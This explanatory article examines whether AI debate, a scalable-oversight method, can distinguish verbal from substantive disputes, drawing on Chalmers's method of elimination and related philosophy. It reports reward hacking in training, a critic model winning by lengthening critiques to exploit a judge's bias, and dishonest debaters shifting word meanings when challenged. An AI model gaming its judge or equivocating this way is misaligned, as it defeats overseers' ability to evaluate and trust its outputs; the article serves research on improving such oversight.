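# Can AI debate tell substantive disagreement from disagreement about words?

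## What is AI debate, and when is a dispute only about words?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides which one wins. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and usually knows less than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and researchers have since used it to train language models.

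The method assumes that the two debaters disagree about the subject. But people sometimes argue at length even though they agree on every relevant fact, because they are using one word in two ways. Philosophers call this a verbal dispute. A judge who doesn't notice that a dispute is verbal will still pick a winner.

### Why a judge needs help

Developers shape much of an AI system's behaviour by having a person or another model rate its answers, then training the system to make highly rated answers more likely. This works only if the rater can tell good answers from bad ones. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, compares the difficulty to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson. The physicist would have a strong incentive to be lazy and little incentive to be correct when the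 layperson cannot tell the difference.

Something similar, called reward hacking, happens in AI training when a system learns to exploit its rater's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and had a weaker model score its solutions. The scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

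Irving and his co-authors arrange tasks by how much a human overseer can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks but can only recognise when others are done well, such as a backflip by an oddly shaped robot. In the hardest cases, the person can't recognise a good answer either, because flaws are too subtle to spot. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but its criticism might also be mistaken and need correcting. In a debate, this exchange continues until the human has heard enough to decide. Debate is one of a family of methods called scalable oversight, which *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes as the attempt to evaluate and steer a more capable system with far fewer resources than that system has.

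### One debate, step by step

In the standard example, two debaters are asked "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge now favors Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until it reaches a limit on the number of statements, or until one debater resigns because they see nothing more they could say to change the judge's mind. The judge then names the winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

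This discussion is odd by human standards because nobody lists all the considerations for and against Bali. If Alice dropped Alaska in her second turn and proposed Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. The complete case for an answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that this path is good evidence about the whole tree if both debaters are strong, since either would have taken a better branch if there were one. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go masters is stronger by watching one game and counting the score. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the public announcement of the idea, compares the judge's position to that of a jury listening to expert witnesses.

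Debate training turns the judge's verdict into a numerical reward. Kenton and colleagues had one copy of a model write a solution and another copy criticise it, then asked the weaker judge model for eight independent votes. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Training then adjusted the model towards whatever had earned more. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy on fresh problems peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without one. The gain depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists the exploitation of judges as an open problem for debate training.

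The original proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, telling the truth is a debater's best strategy for winning, and developers need no separate way of recognising honesty. Irving and his co-authors treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and not in others. Their first test used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six pixels chosen at random. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of games if the liar had to commit in advance to a particular false digit, and 74.4% if the liar could leave the false digit open.

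"AI safety via debate" also offers a mathematical analogy, in which the judge is a fast procedure *H* that takes a statement and returns true or false. A two-turn debate about a question *q* then has the form ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*): Alice wins if she can find a statement *x* that survives every reply *y* from Bob. Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Without debaters, a judge working at the same speed can settle only problems in P, a class thought to be much smaller. The paper presents this result as an analogy. One of its idealisations is that *H* gives every statement exactly one truth value, which matters here because an English sentence has a truth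 value only once it is clear what its words mean.

### The man, the tree and the squirrel

The best-known story about a dispute over words comes from *What Pragmatism Means*, a lecture the American philosopher William James published in 1907. James came back from a walk to find his camping party arguing fiercely about a squirrel clinging to one side of a tree trunk and a man standing on the other. The man moves quickly round the tree to see the squirrel, but the squirrel moves just as fast and keeps the trunk between them. The man certainly goes round the tree, but the party disagreed about whether he also goes round the squirrel.

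The camp had split evenly, and each side asked James to join it and give it a majority. He declined and instead distinguished two meanings of "going round." If it means being to the north of the squirrel, then to the east, the south and the west, the man goes round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, he does not, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. James told the campers that they were all both right and wrong, depending on which meaning they had in mind. One or two called this an evasion and said that they meant "just plain honest English 'round,'" but most accepted it.

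David Chalmers opens *Verbal Disputes* with the squirrel case and uses it to develop a set of definitions. A dispute over a sentence is *verbal* when the parties disagree about what some expression in the sentence means, and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. The disagreement about meaning must explain the dispute in the right way. If two people fall out over a word and then contradict each other about everything out of spite, their later disputes are not verbal just because a disagreement over a word caused them.

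Chalmers's account also covers the campers who wanted the plain English meaning of "go round". Suppose both sides use the phrase to mean whatever English speakers mean by it, and English speakers mean only one thing. Then both sides mean the same thing, and one of them is mistaken. Chalmers still counts the dispute as verbal, because the mistake is about English and the two sides agree about what the squirrel did. A judge could therefore correctly rule for one side without anyone learning more about the squirrel.

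A *substantive* dispute is one that remains when the parties use their words in the same way. Chalmers's example is an argument over whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer. The two sides would list different people as murderers, but they can agree on what "murderer" means, and clarifying the word won't settle what happened.

Many real disputes are *partly verbal*, because they arise partly from a difference over what words mean and partly from a difference over the subject. Suppose one camper uses "go round" in the compass sense and believes that the man made a full circuit of the tree. Another uses it in the front-and-back sense and believes that the man gave up halfway. If they both adopt the compass sense, they will still disagree about whether he went round.

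The same gap can also hide a disagreement. Suppose two campers both say that the man goes round the squirrel. The first means that he passes to the north, east, south and west of it. The second means that he passes in front of it and behind it, and wrongly thinks that the squirrel sat still. They accept the same sentence but disagree about what the squirrel did. This is *verbal agreement*, and it is harder to catch than a verbal dispute because people seldom examine a sentence they all accept. In a debate, it can arise when the judge accepts a debater's statement in a sense the debater did not intend.

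These labels apply to disputes rather than to sentences. Chalmers points out that "The man goes around the squirrel" can be the subject of a substantive dispute, for instance between two people who agree that the man circled some animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse. Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it and what else they agree about, so nobody can remove the verbal ones from a list of debate questions in advance. One pair of debaters may argue a question on its merits while another pair argues about a word, and an outsider needs to know something about what each side believes to tell which is happening. Philosophers have devised tests for this.

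A verbal dispute can be important. Whether an act counts as torture, or whether someone has fulfilled a contract, may depend on the meaning of a word and still greatly affect people's lives. Chalmers reserves the phrase "*mere* verbal dispute" for cases where nothing important depends on how the word is used.

### The squirrel before a judge

Suppose James had cast the deciding vote. Alice argues that the man goes round the squirrel, because he has stood to the north, east, south and west of it. Bob argues that he does not, because the squirrel has faced him throughout. Both observations are true, so neither debater can refute the other. The claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie doesn't help here, because neither debater has lied.

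The judge still votes, probably for the sense of "go round" that comes more naturally or that one debater has made more vivid. If six of eight votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 under the rule that Kenton and his co-authors used, just as she would for a convincing solution to an algebra problem. Training then makes the model more likely to answer "yes" and to talk about compass points. It treats the verdict as a fact about the squirrel, although the debaters agreed from the start about everything the squirrel did. Barnes and her co-authors told their human judges that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and to make true claims. That instruction would make matters worse, because a judge who believed it would try to work out which debater in the squirrel debate was lying.

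The basic game can let a judge declare a tie, as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) mentions, but a tie doesn't show whether the arguments were evenly matched or the question had two meanings. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), Radharapu, Revel and colleagues gave five language models questions on which people divide, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The models often stayed neutral when asked directly, but most of them usually picked a side when judging a debate, even though they could declare a tie. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in about a tenth of debates and GPT-4o in somewhat more than a third, while the small Llama 3.1 8B did so in over 60%. Each judge's rate hardly changed when other models did the debating, which suggests that the tendency to pick a side depends on the judge much more than on the arguments. These figures are only indirect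 evidence about squirrel cases, because the models are from 2024 and the questions mix differences over values and facts with differences over words.

Disputes only about words should be rare in school-style mathematics, where Kenton and his co-authors ran their experiment. But they see the greatest need for debate in work without an answer key, such as summarising long documents, open-ended research and judgments of value. The meanings of words are probably less settled in that kind of work.

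An ambiguous word can cause two problems, which need different remedies. In the first, one debater shifts between senses. Alice shows by the compass points that the man goes round the squirrel, then concludes that he must at some moment have stood behind it. Her premise is true in one sense of "go round", but her conclusion follows only from the other. This is traditionally called equivocation. Barnes and colleagues found something similar in their debates about physics problems. Debaters had 250 characters to refer to concepts the judge had never met, and the dishonest debater, when challenged, would claim to have meant whatever was most convenient. The liar in the digit game gained by leaving the false digit open, and an ambiguous word gives a debater similar freedom without a visible change of position. The team responded with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy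 of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the statement.

In the second problem, each debater uses a term in one sense throughout, but their senses differ. Alice always means the compass points, while Bob always means front and back. This can happen to honest debaters as easily as to dishonest ones. Neither debater has contradicted themselves, so neither can expose an inconsistency in the other, and a saved copy of Alice, asked what she meant, will give the same answer she would. The problem can be found only by comparing her answer with Bob's.

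## By what tests do philosophers call a dispute verbal?

In the squirrel debate, Alice and Bob can each explain what they mean by "go round", and comparing their explanations shows that they agree about the squirrel. Most disputes are harder to diagnose, because people who use "fish", "planet" or "free will" competently often can't define these words, and some are wrong about what they themselves mean. Chalmers considers several proposed criteria for a verbal dispute and finds counterexamples to each before offering his own. Below, *S* is the disputed sentence, which one party accepts and the other rejects.

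### Comparing definitions and claims

On the most direct proposal, a dispute over a sentence S is verbal if S is equivalent by definition to a sentence S1 for one party and to a different sentence S2 for the other, and the parties agree on whether each is true. In the squirrel case, S1 spells out the compass sense of "go round" and S2 the front-and-back sense. The dispute counts as verbal because all the campers accept S1 and reject S2.

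Chalmers requires the equivalence to hold by definition, because he thinks any weaker kind would count some substantive disputes as verbal. Suppose it were enough for each party to believe that S and its replacement must be true or false together. Two mathematicians who disagree about an unproved theorem would then have a verbal dispute. One thinks the theorem is necessarily true, and so equivalent in this sense to "1 + 1 = 2". The other thinks it is necessarily false, and so equivalent to "1 + 1 = 3". They agree about both sums, but they still disagree about the theorem.

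Chalmers accepts that a dispute which meets this condition is normally verbal, but many verbal disputes don't meet it. His example comes from *Moby-Dick*, whose narrator Ishmael insists, against the naturalist Linnaeus, that the whale is a fish. Ishmael lists lungs and warm blood as differences between whales and other fish. He and Linnaeus could agree that whales resemble typical fish on the surface and resemble mammals in the ways that matter to biologists. They differ only over which resemblance should decide whether something is called a "fish". But neither needs to have a definition of "fish", so there may be no S1 and S2 to compare.

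The definitions people give can also mislead. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, imagines one person who believes that "bachelor" means any man and another who believes that it means any unmarried person. Both could be wrong about their own usage. If they went through examples together, they might discover that they both apply the word only to unmarried men. A judge who compared only their definitions would wrongly conclude that they mean different things by the word.

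Another proposal compares the claims that the parties make. A *proposition* is the claim that a sentence expresses, and the same sentence can express different propositions for different speakers. On this proposal, a dispute over a sentence S is verbal if and only if S expresses *p* for one party and *q* for the other, the first asserts *p*, the second denies *q*, and both agree that *p* is true and *q* is false. This test correctly classifies the whale dispute as verbal. Ishmael asserts that whales belong to a kind with a certain look and way of life, Linnaeus denies that they belong to a certain biological kind, and each can accept the other's claim without defining anything.

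The proposal fails for the campers who insist that they are using "round" in its ordinary English sense. Chalmers calls this the *deferential squirrel case*, because both sides defer to their language community about what the word means. Their dispute is still verbal, but one side asserts the same proposition that the other denies, so there is no second proposition for them to agree on.

The philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson gives a more everyday example, which Cohnitz quotes. Fozzy, an American, says that more than seven billion people live on earth. Guido, a native German speaker, replies that there are far fewer. The German word *Billion* means 10<sup>12</sup>, and Guido thinks the English word does too. Since both men are speaking English and intend the standard meaning, Guido has denied exactly what Fozzy asserted, even though they agree on roughly how many people there are.

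Chalmers calls disputes like these *broadly* verbal, and reserves *narrowly* verbal for disputes in which the parties express different propositions. AI debaters could easily have broadly verbal disputes. For example, two copies of a language model might both use a word in its standard public sense while one of them misjudges what that sense covers.

### Imagined communities and beliefs about meaning

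Eli Hirsch proposed a test that removes the effect of deference. In Chalmers's paraphrase, we imagine one community in which everyone talks as the first party does, and another in which everyone talks as the second does. The dispute is verbal if and only if the two parties, interpreting these languages correctly, would agree that each speaks the truth in their own language. In a community of people who all talk like Guido, "billion" means 10<sup>12</sup>, so it is true there that fewer than seven billion people live on earth, and Fozzy would have no reason to object. The deferential squirrel case counts as verbal for the same reason.

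Chalmers replies with two cases in which the mistake about meaning has nothing to do with deference. In one, Sue has said something false without believing it was false. A says Sue did not lie, but B says she did, because B thinks any false statement is a lie. B has not thought enough about the concept, and on reflection accepts that Sue did not lie. In a community of people like B, everyone would share A's concept of lying and would at first make B's mistake. B's statement would be false there too, so on Hirsch's test the dispute is not verbal. But A and B agreed from the start about what Sue said, what she believed and how badly she behaved.

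The other case depends on a theory of vagueness in which a sharp boundary separates people who are tall from people who are not, although nobody can know where it lies. Two people who accept this theory might know someone's exact height and still disagree about whether that person is tall. They both use "tall" with the same meaning, and would do so in the imagined communities. Chalmers counts their dispute as verbal because they agree about the person's height and every other relevant fact.

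His own account counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly because of a disagreement about meaning, and this covers all these cases. B is wrong about what "lie" means, Guido is wrong about what "billion" means, and each dispute results from the mistake about meaning.

The words "in virtue of" cause the difficulty. The account works best if speakers always have beliefs about what their words mean, even if they could not state them, and some philosophers deny this. Others might accept that the campers have such beliefs but deny that these beliefs explain the dispute. Perhaps the campers first disagree about whether this is a case of going round, and form their opinions about the phrase as a result. Chalmers says he does not know whether this objection is correct. He suggests falling back on the counterfactual that if the parties agreed about the meaning of the word, they would, if reasonable,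 agree about S. *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, a set of his lecture slides, gives two examples: if we agree on what "planet" means, we will agree about whether Pluto is a planet, but we may agree on what "killed" means and still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

This version has exceptions too. Settling the meaning of a word might make two people so co-operative that they drop a substantive dispute. Timothy Williamson suggested a harder case to Chalmers. Some logicians reject the law of excluded middle, which states that "*P* or not *P*" is always true. Their dispute with classical logicians looks substantive, even though it seems to come from a disagreement about the meaning of "not". Chalmers answers that the dispute would plausibly be verbal if both sides accepted that "not" could have either meaning and disagreed only about how it is actually used. If one side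 thinks that no word could have the other side's meaning, they disagree about more than usage.

Cohnitz objects to basing the account on beliefs about meaning. Studies of language learning suggest that children use words competently before they can make judgments about words, so a child may have no beliefs, even tacit ones, about what "dog" means. It is also hard to say which false belief Guido holds. If he deferred to English speakers in his thoughts as well as his speech, he would correctly believe that "seven billion" means seven billion. Cohnitz would instead look at how each speaker is disposed to apply the word in every situation that, for all they know, might be the actual one. If the world's population were eight thousand million, Fozzy would say that it was more than seven billion and Guido would say that it was not.

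This change makes AI debaters easier to study, because people can give a language model cases and record how it classifies them without first deciding whether it has beliefs about meaning. But a word's full pattern of use covers unlimited cases, so two debaters may classify a hundred of them alike and still differ on the one in dispute.

### The method of elimination

James resolved the squirrel dispute by separating two senses of "go round". That requires someone to identify the senses, which is difficult for a word like "fish". Chalmers therefore recommends a procedure in which nobody has to analyse the meaning of the disputed word *T*:

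1. Bar the parties from using *T*, along with any terms that they both accept as synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence *S′* in the remaining vocabulary such that the parties disagree substantively about S′, and this disagreement is part of their dispute over S.
3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute is not wholly verbal, or there is at least a substantive dispute close to it.
4. If there is no such sentence, the original dispute is wholly verbal, unless the parties have run out of words in which to state a real disagreement.

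Two people who disagree about whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer can still disagree, without using the word "murderer", about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife, so their dispute is not wholly verbal. Two people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may well agree about everything astronomers have measured. If they can't use the word "planet", it is hard to find anything left for them to dispute, which suggests that they were arguing about the word.

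S′ does not have to be a paraphrase of S. "He slashed her neck" doesn't mean the same as "he is a murderer", and the method would be of little use if people needed exact definitions to apply it. Chalmers's working rule, again a counterfactual, is that a dispute over S′ is part of a dispute over S if reasonable parties who came to agree that S′ was true would also agree that S was true, and if they came to agree that S′ was false, they would agree that S was false.

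Without a restriction, this rule would count some verbal disputes as substantive. The people arguing about Pluto might also disagree about whether traditions should be respected, or about whether scientific terms should be used in whatever way is most useful to science. They might accept the president of the astronomical society as the authority on the word "planet" but disagree about who the president is. Settling any of these questions could end the argument about Pluto, but only by settling what "planet" means. Chalmers therefore excludes any S′ that bears on S only through a claim about language. A judge applying the method would need to watch for such cases, because a debater who wanted the Pluto dispute to look substantive could truthfully report a disagreement about the value of tradition.

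The method can also point to a substantive dispute when the original was wholly verbal. Chalmers describes this possibility abstractly. As an example, suppose Jo says that a bridge is safe, meaning that it can carry a car, and Mo says that it is not safe, meaning that it cannot carry a lorry. They agree that it can carry a car but not a lorry, so their dispute about "safe" is verbal. But Jo believes that the bridge has steel beams and would not trust it with a car otherwise, while Mo believes that it has none and would trust it with a lorry if it did. If they agreed about the beams, either way, they would also agree on the sentence "The bridge is safe". The question about the beams therefore passes the test, although it didn't cause the dispute. Chalmers thinks that this matters little in practice, because the parties have at least found something real to discuss.

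### Free will and the subscript gambit

Chalmers applies the method at greater length to an old dispute about free will. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists hold that people could have free will even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny this. A sceptic might suspect that the two sides just mean different things by "free will".

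With "free will" barred, the two may still disagree about whether determinism is compatible with moral responsibility. That would be a sign of a substantive dispute, although one could bar "moral responsibility" and repeat the test to be sure. Or they may agree that determinism leaves room for limited responsibility, but not for the kind that would justify punishing people because they deserve it. Then they differ only over how much responsibility "free will" requires. Chalmers suggests that P.F. Strawson and Galen Strawson have the substantive dispute, while J.J.C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may have the verbal one. For other philosophers, the dispute is about whether a person could have acted differently.

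For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers uses a special version of the method that he calls the *subscript gambit*. Suppose one party says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and the other says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They give up the word "freedom" and call the first ability "freedom<sub>1</sub>" and the second "freedom<sub>2</sub>". They then look for disagreements that they can state with the new terms, such as whether moral responsibility requires freedom<sub>2</sub> or whether freedom<sub>1</sub> is what people truly value. If they agree about what each ability makes possible and how valuable it is, their dispute was probably verbal.

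If the parties still disagree about which of the two is *really* freedom, Chalmers replies that their question could be about how a community uses the word, which linguists or sociologists could investigate, or about the concept that people use in their thinking, which psychologists could study. He doesn't see what else could depend on the answer. Suppose a prize paid out only if the man went round the squirrel. Much would then depend on the answer, but anyone who knew how the man and the squirrel moved could settle it by studying English. In contrast, if the path of an asteroid heading for the earth depended on the location of a single particle, research into usage couldn't establish where the particle was.

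Adding new subscripts to a term isn't enough to show that a dispute was verbal. Restall (2015) makes this point with a simple formal model in *Merely Verbal Disputes and Coordinating on Logical Constants*. He describes a language partly by its rules about which assertions and denials can be coherently combined. The notation *X* ⊢ *Y* means that it is incoherent to assert everything in *X* while denying everything in *Y*. Suppose Alice asserts a sentence *C* and Bob denies it. Let *t*<sub>A</sub> and *t*<sub>B</sub> translate Alice's and Bob's languages, respectively, into a shared language. The translations resolve the dispute if *t*<sub>A</sub>(*C*) ⊬ *t*<sub>B</sub>(*C*), meaning someone could coherently assert Alice's translated sentence while denying Bob's. In the squirrel case, translating one side's "goes round" as "goes round<sub>1</sub>" and the other's as "goes round<sub>2</sub>"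 resolves the dispute.

The trouble is that any dispute can be resolved this way. One can build a larger language that contains both vocabularies, with Alice's words and Bob's words kept separate and no rules connecting them. Alice can then say that Simpson is a murderer<sub>A</sub> and Bob can say that he is not a murderer<sub>B</sub> without contradicting each other. Restall calls this "the way of the undergraduate relativist." It removes the contradiction over "murderer" without settling whether Simpson killed anyone. The subscript gambit avoids this problem only because the parties must go on to compare, in words they share, what they believe about X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. If a losing debater announces that it meant "murderer<sub>A</sub>" all along, the judge still needs to ask what Simpson did.

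Chalmers presents elimination as a heuristic, not a definition of a verbal dispute or a mechanical procedure for detecting one. It could not be either, since the second step requires the parties to tell whether their disagreement about S′ is itself verbal. If they can't, they can bar words from S′ and try again. The method lets people use cases they find clear to help decide cases they find unclear. Its negative results need more caution than its positive ones. The fourth step applies when no suitable S′ exists, but people can observe only that the parties haven't found one, which may be because they lacked imagination or time.

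### When the words run out

Sometimes a search for S′ fails because of vocabulary exhaustion, meaning the language has no other words for the subject. Chalmers imagines a language whose only predicate is "tall". If its speakers bar the word, they can no longer state a disagreement about someone's height, though they may well have one.

Chalmers thinks that people in a moral dispute can run out of other words for stating their disagreement, even in a language with as many words as English. For example, a consequentialist, who judges an act only by its consequences, may disagree with a Kantian, who doesn't, about when an act is right. If they bar the word "right", they can argue about what people ought to do, but "ought" is too close to "right" to help much. If they bar "ought" and every other moral word too, they may find that they agree about every fact they can still state, though they could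 still disagree about what to do. Chalmers concludes that they have reached *bedrock*, a substantive dispute involving a concept so basic (a *bedrock concept*) that no one can explain the dispute in more basic terms. A dispute about whether mice are conscious may end in the same way, since "mice have experiences" and "there is something it is like to be a mouse" only restate the claim.

A disputant shouldn't be able to exempt a word from the method just by calling it bedrock, and Chalmers says that such a claim is rarely plausible. If two people agree on everything they can say about an object without using "car" or its synonyms, but disagree about whether it is a car, they are disagreeing about the word. His candidates for bedrock include consciousness, some moral and epistemic uses of "ought", negation, existence and perhaps explanation. He admits that he has no foolproof way of deciding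 which words are bedrock, and people who disagree about the subject often disagree about that too. Daniel Dennett argues that once we know what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty. Suppose two people agree about everything a mouse can do but disagree about whether it is conscious. Their dispute is verbal if Dennett is right and substantive if Chalmers is right. The method of elimination gives the same result either way, because the two people can't find an S′.

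Interpreting people charitably does not solve this problem. Hirsch recommends choosing the interpretation on which speakers make fewer mistakes. If well-informed people in one community say "Only humans are conscious" and those in another say "Flies are conscious", a charitable interpreter would tend to conclude that they mean different things. That may be correct if one group means reflective self-awareness and the other means the ability to perceive. But Chalmers argues that people can share a basic concept and still be badly wrong about what it applies to, in which case the interpreter would explain away a real disagreement.

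Cohnitz thinks the appeal to bedrock lets philosophical disputes "off the hook too easily". He borrows an example from another of Chalmers's papers, in which humans and Martians look at two apples on a table. The humans count two objects, while the Martians count three because they treat the pair of apples as a further object. The two groups could agree that there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects". But they might still argue about which objects really exist, if each has its own basic concept of existence and cannot acquire the other's. On Cohnitz's reading of Chalmers, this dispute is substantive because it has reached bedrock, but Cohnitz thinks the two groups are still talking past each other.

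Cohnitz therefore distinguishes two kinds of conceptual disagreement. A disagreement is *shallow* if reasonable parties would stop disagreeing once someone separated the different meanings, using concepts available to both. It is *deep* if the parties mean different things but can't draw the distinction that would reveal this. Only shallow disagreements produce merely verbal disputes, because he thinks a merely verbal dispute should be easy to resolve. He concedes that none of these heuristics can establish whether a particular dispute about logic or existence is deep or substantive.

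Restall suggests that words such as "and", "not" and "all" may be a special case. He argues that fixing their meanings can help coordinate a dialogue, and that in a certain sense it might be impossible to have a merely verbal dispute about them. Cohnitz agrees that disputes about logic are probably not merely verbal, but he thinks they could still come entirely from a difference in concepts.

Many questions that developers might put to AI debaters, such as what a document states or whether a program works, are far from bedrock. Value judgments are closer, and Kenton et al. list them among the tasks that most need debate. A judge who treated every failed search for S′ as proof of a verbal dispute would wrongly dismiss some moral disagreements.

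### Do the parties have to mean it?

In *Merely Verbal Disputes*, Jenkins (2013) counts a dispute as merely verbal when the parties are sincerely engaged in what looks like a dispute, do not disagree about its subject matter, and appear to disagree only because they use some relevant part of language differently. This definition does not require that anyone be able to resolve the dispute. Cohnitz and Marques (2013), in *Disagreements*, summarise the reasons for omitting that requirement. A dispute can be merely verbal even if the parties lack the neutral vocabulary that would end it, or have that vocabulary but stubbornly refuse to use it. Jenkins also holds that a dispute's subject matter depends on its context. Among people writing a dictionary, for example, an argument over "go round" could really be about what the phrase means.

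The sincerity requirement rules out actors and devil's advocates. Jenkins argues that two actors who contradict each other on stage are not having a merely verbal dispute. Cohnitz points out that Chalmers's counterfactual test would wrongly count the exchange as one, because the actors already agree about S and so would also agree about S if they agreed on what its words mean.

AI debaters often act as devil's advocates. The dishonest debater in an experiment defends an answer because the experimenters assigned it or because it might win. If a merely verbal dispute requires sincerity, such a debater can never take part in one, however differently the two sides use their words. In *Merely Verbal Disputes and Common Ground*, Miller (2022) revises Jenkins's definition using *common ground*, roughly what participants jointly take for granted during a conversation. Miller argues that this better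 explains devil's advocates. The tests in this section can be adapted similarly, by applying them to the positions the debaters defend rather than to their beliefs.

Cohnitz adds that at least one party must feel that there is a disagreement. On one reading he discusses, the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and W.V. Quine both thought that we find out what exists by looking at what our best scientific theory assumes. Carnap thought it was a bad idea to call this "ontology" and Quine saw no harm in it, and many later philosophers took them to be opponents. If Carnap and Quine knew that they agreed, Cohnitz would not call this a verbal dispute, since only outsiders were confused. In AI debate, however, the judge who decides the winner is an outsider, and could mistake a difference in wording for a difference over the facts even if the debaters understood each other perfectly.

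### A verbal dispute can be about a good question

According to Cohnitz and Marques, Balcerak Jackson argues in "Verbal Disputes and Substantiveness" that when parties talk past each other, something has gone wrong with their conversation, but this alone does not show that the question they are arguing about is insubstantial. For example, Fozzy and Guido's argument about how many people live on earth is verbal, but the question has a correct answer.

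Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, explains why verbalness and nonsubstantivity are different properties. She starts from the philosopher Ted Sider's account, on which a yes-or-no question is *nonsubstantive* if it contains a word with at least two equally good candidate meanings, and the answer is yes on one of them and no on another. For example, the answer to "Is the pope a bachelor?" is yes if a bachelor is any unmarried man, but no if he must also be eligible to marry. "Was Kant a bachelor?" is different, because the answer is yes on either meaning. For Sider, a good meaning is one that fits how people use the word and follows the objective divisions of nature. Knoll leaves the standard open, so meanings could also be judged by, for example, how useful they are for research.

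Knoll describes two people, Ada and Bertie, who disagree about the sentence "The pope is a bachelor". If they know the same facts about the pope but use "bachelor" in different senses, their dispute is verbal. If they both mean "unmarried man" but Bertie wrongly believes that the pope has a wife, their dispute is real, even though the sentence is nonsubstantive. The speakers' actual meanings determine whether a dispute is merely verbal, but a question is nonsubstantive because of the meanings available for its words. Each is weak evidence of the other, because a word with several good meanings gives people more opportunities to use it differently.

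The two do coincide on some narrower definitions. When Hirsch calls a philosophical dispute merely verbal, he usually means that the parties' languages describe the world equally well, so nothing is lost by choosing either one. Disputes over how a word should be used are different, since each party may know exactly what the other means and they may still have something to argue about.

For AI debate, this allows two separate checks, one of the questions beforehand and one during the debate itself. No one can screen out verbal disputes in advance, but a reviewer could search the questions for words whose rival meanings would change the answer. The reviewer would find "Is the pope a bachelor?" and rewrite it. A question about whether seven billion people live on earth would need no rewriting, so if one side misunderstood the number, the reviewer would have to notice that during the debate.

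Calling a dispute verbal may not end it. In *Two Species of Merely Verbal Disputes*, Belleri (2018) examines the philosophical dispute over material composition, which is about when several things make up a further thing. She finds that the charge of being merely verbal is less decisive there than one might expect.

### What each test requires

Philosophers have not settled on a single test. *A Puzzle About Disputes and Disagreements* identifies four principles for deciding whether a dispute is genuine or merely verbal, and shows that they are incompatible, though each is plausible on its own. Its example is a dispute over whether Sarai lied in Genesis 12, where Abram has her say that she is his sister.

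The tests also need different kinds of evidence. Answers to rephrased questions are the easiest for a judge to collect, because they are just more statements in the debate. But a debater who benefits from confusion can easily manipulate them by refusing to rephrase its claim or by offering an irrelevant disagreement as S′. Evidence about counterfactual behaviour is harder to get from people, because they can't forget what they have just said, but experimenters can restart a copy of a language model from the same point and give it a different definition.

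| Test | Evidence it needs | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional equivalence | Each party's definition of the word, and their opinions of the sentences that result | Words without definitions ("fish"), or people who misdescribe their own usage ("bachelor") |
| Distinct propositions | What S means in each party's mouth, and whether they accept each other's claims | Parties who defer to a shared public meaning ("go round", "billion") |
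| Two imagined communities | Counterfactual behaviour: what S would mean if everyone talked like one of the parties | Mistakes about meaning that don't come from deference ("lie", "tall") |
| Dispute arises from disagreement about meaning | Beliefs about meaning, including tacit ones, and a reason to think that they explain the dispute | Speakers who have no such beliefs, or disputes in which the order of explanation is unclear |
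| Agreement about the word would end the dispute | Counterfactual behaviour: what the parties would say about S if they shared a meaning | Unreasonable parties, or agreement that changes their minds for unrelated reasons |
| Method of elimination | Answers to questions rephrased without the disputed word | Vocabulary exhaustion, an incomplete search, or an S′ that matters only through a claim about language |
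| Subscript gambit | Each party's answer to "What is X?", and their answers to further questions about X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> | Bedrock concepts, or parties who separate their vocabularies and compare nothing else |

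## Can cross-examination stop a debater from shifting the meaning of a term?

When a test relies on asking debaters what they mean, a debater who benefits from confusion can give whichever answer helps them at the time. Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving introduced cross-examination to deal with this in OpenAI's 2019 debates between people.

### Physics in 250 characters

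The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that require understanding physical concepts but little mathematics. One problem is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The debaters understood the problems well and the judges did not, so the debaters could stand in for a capable AI system and the judges for its weaker overseer. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, which a small improvement over a baseline would not show.

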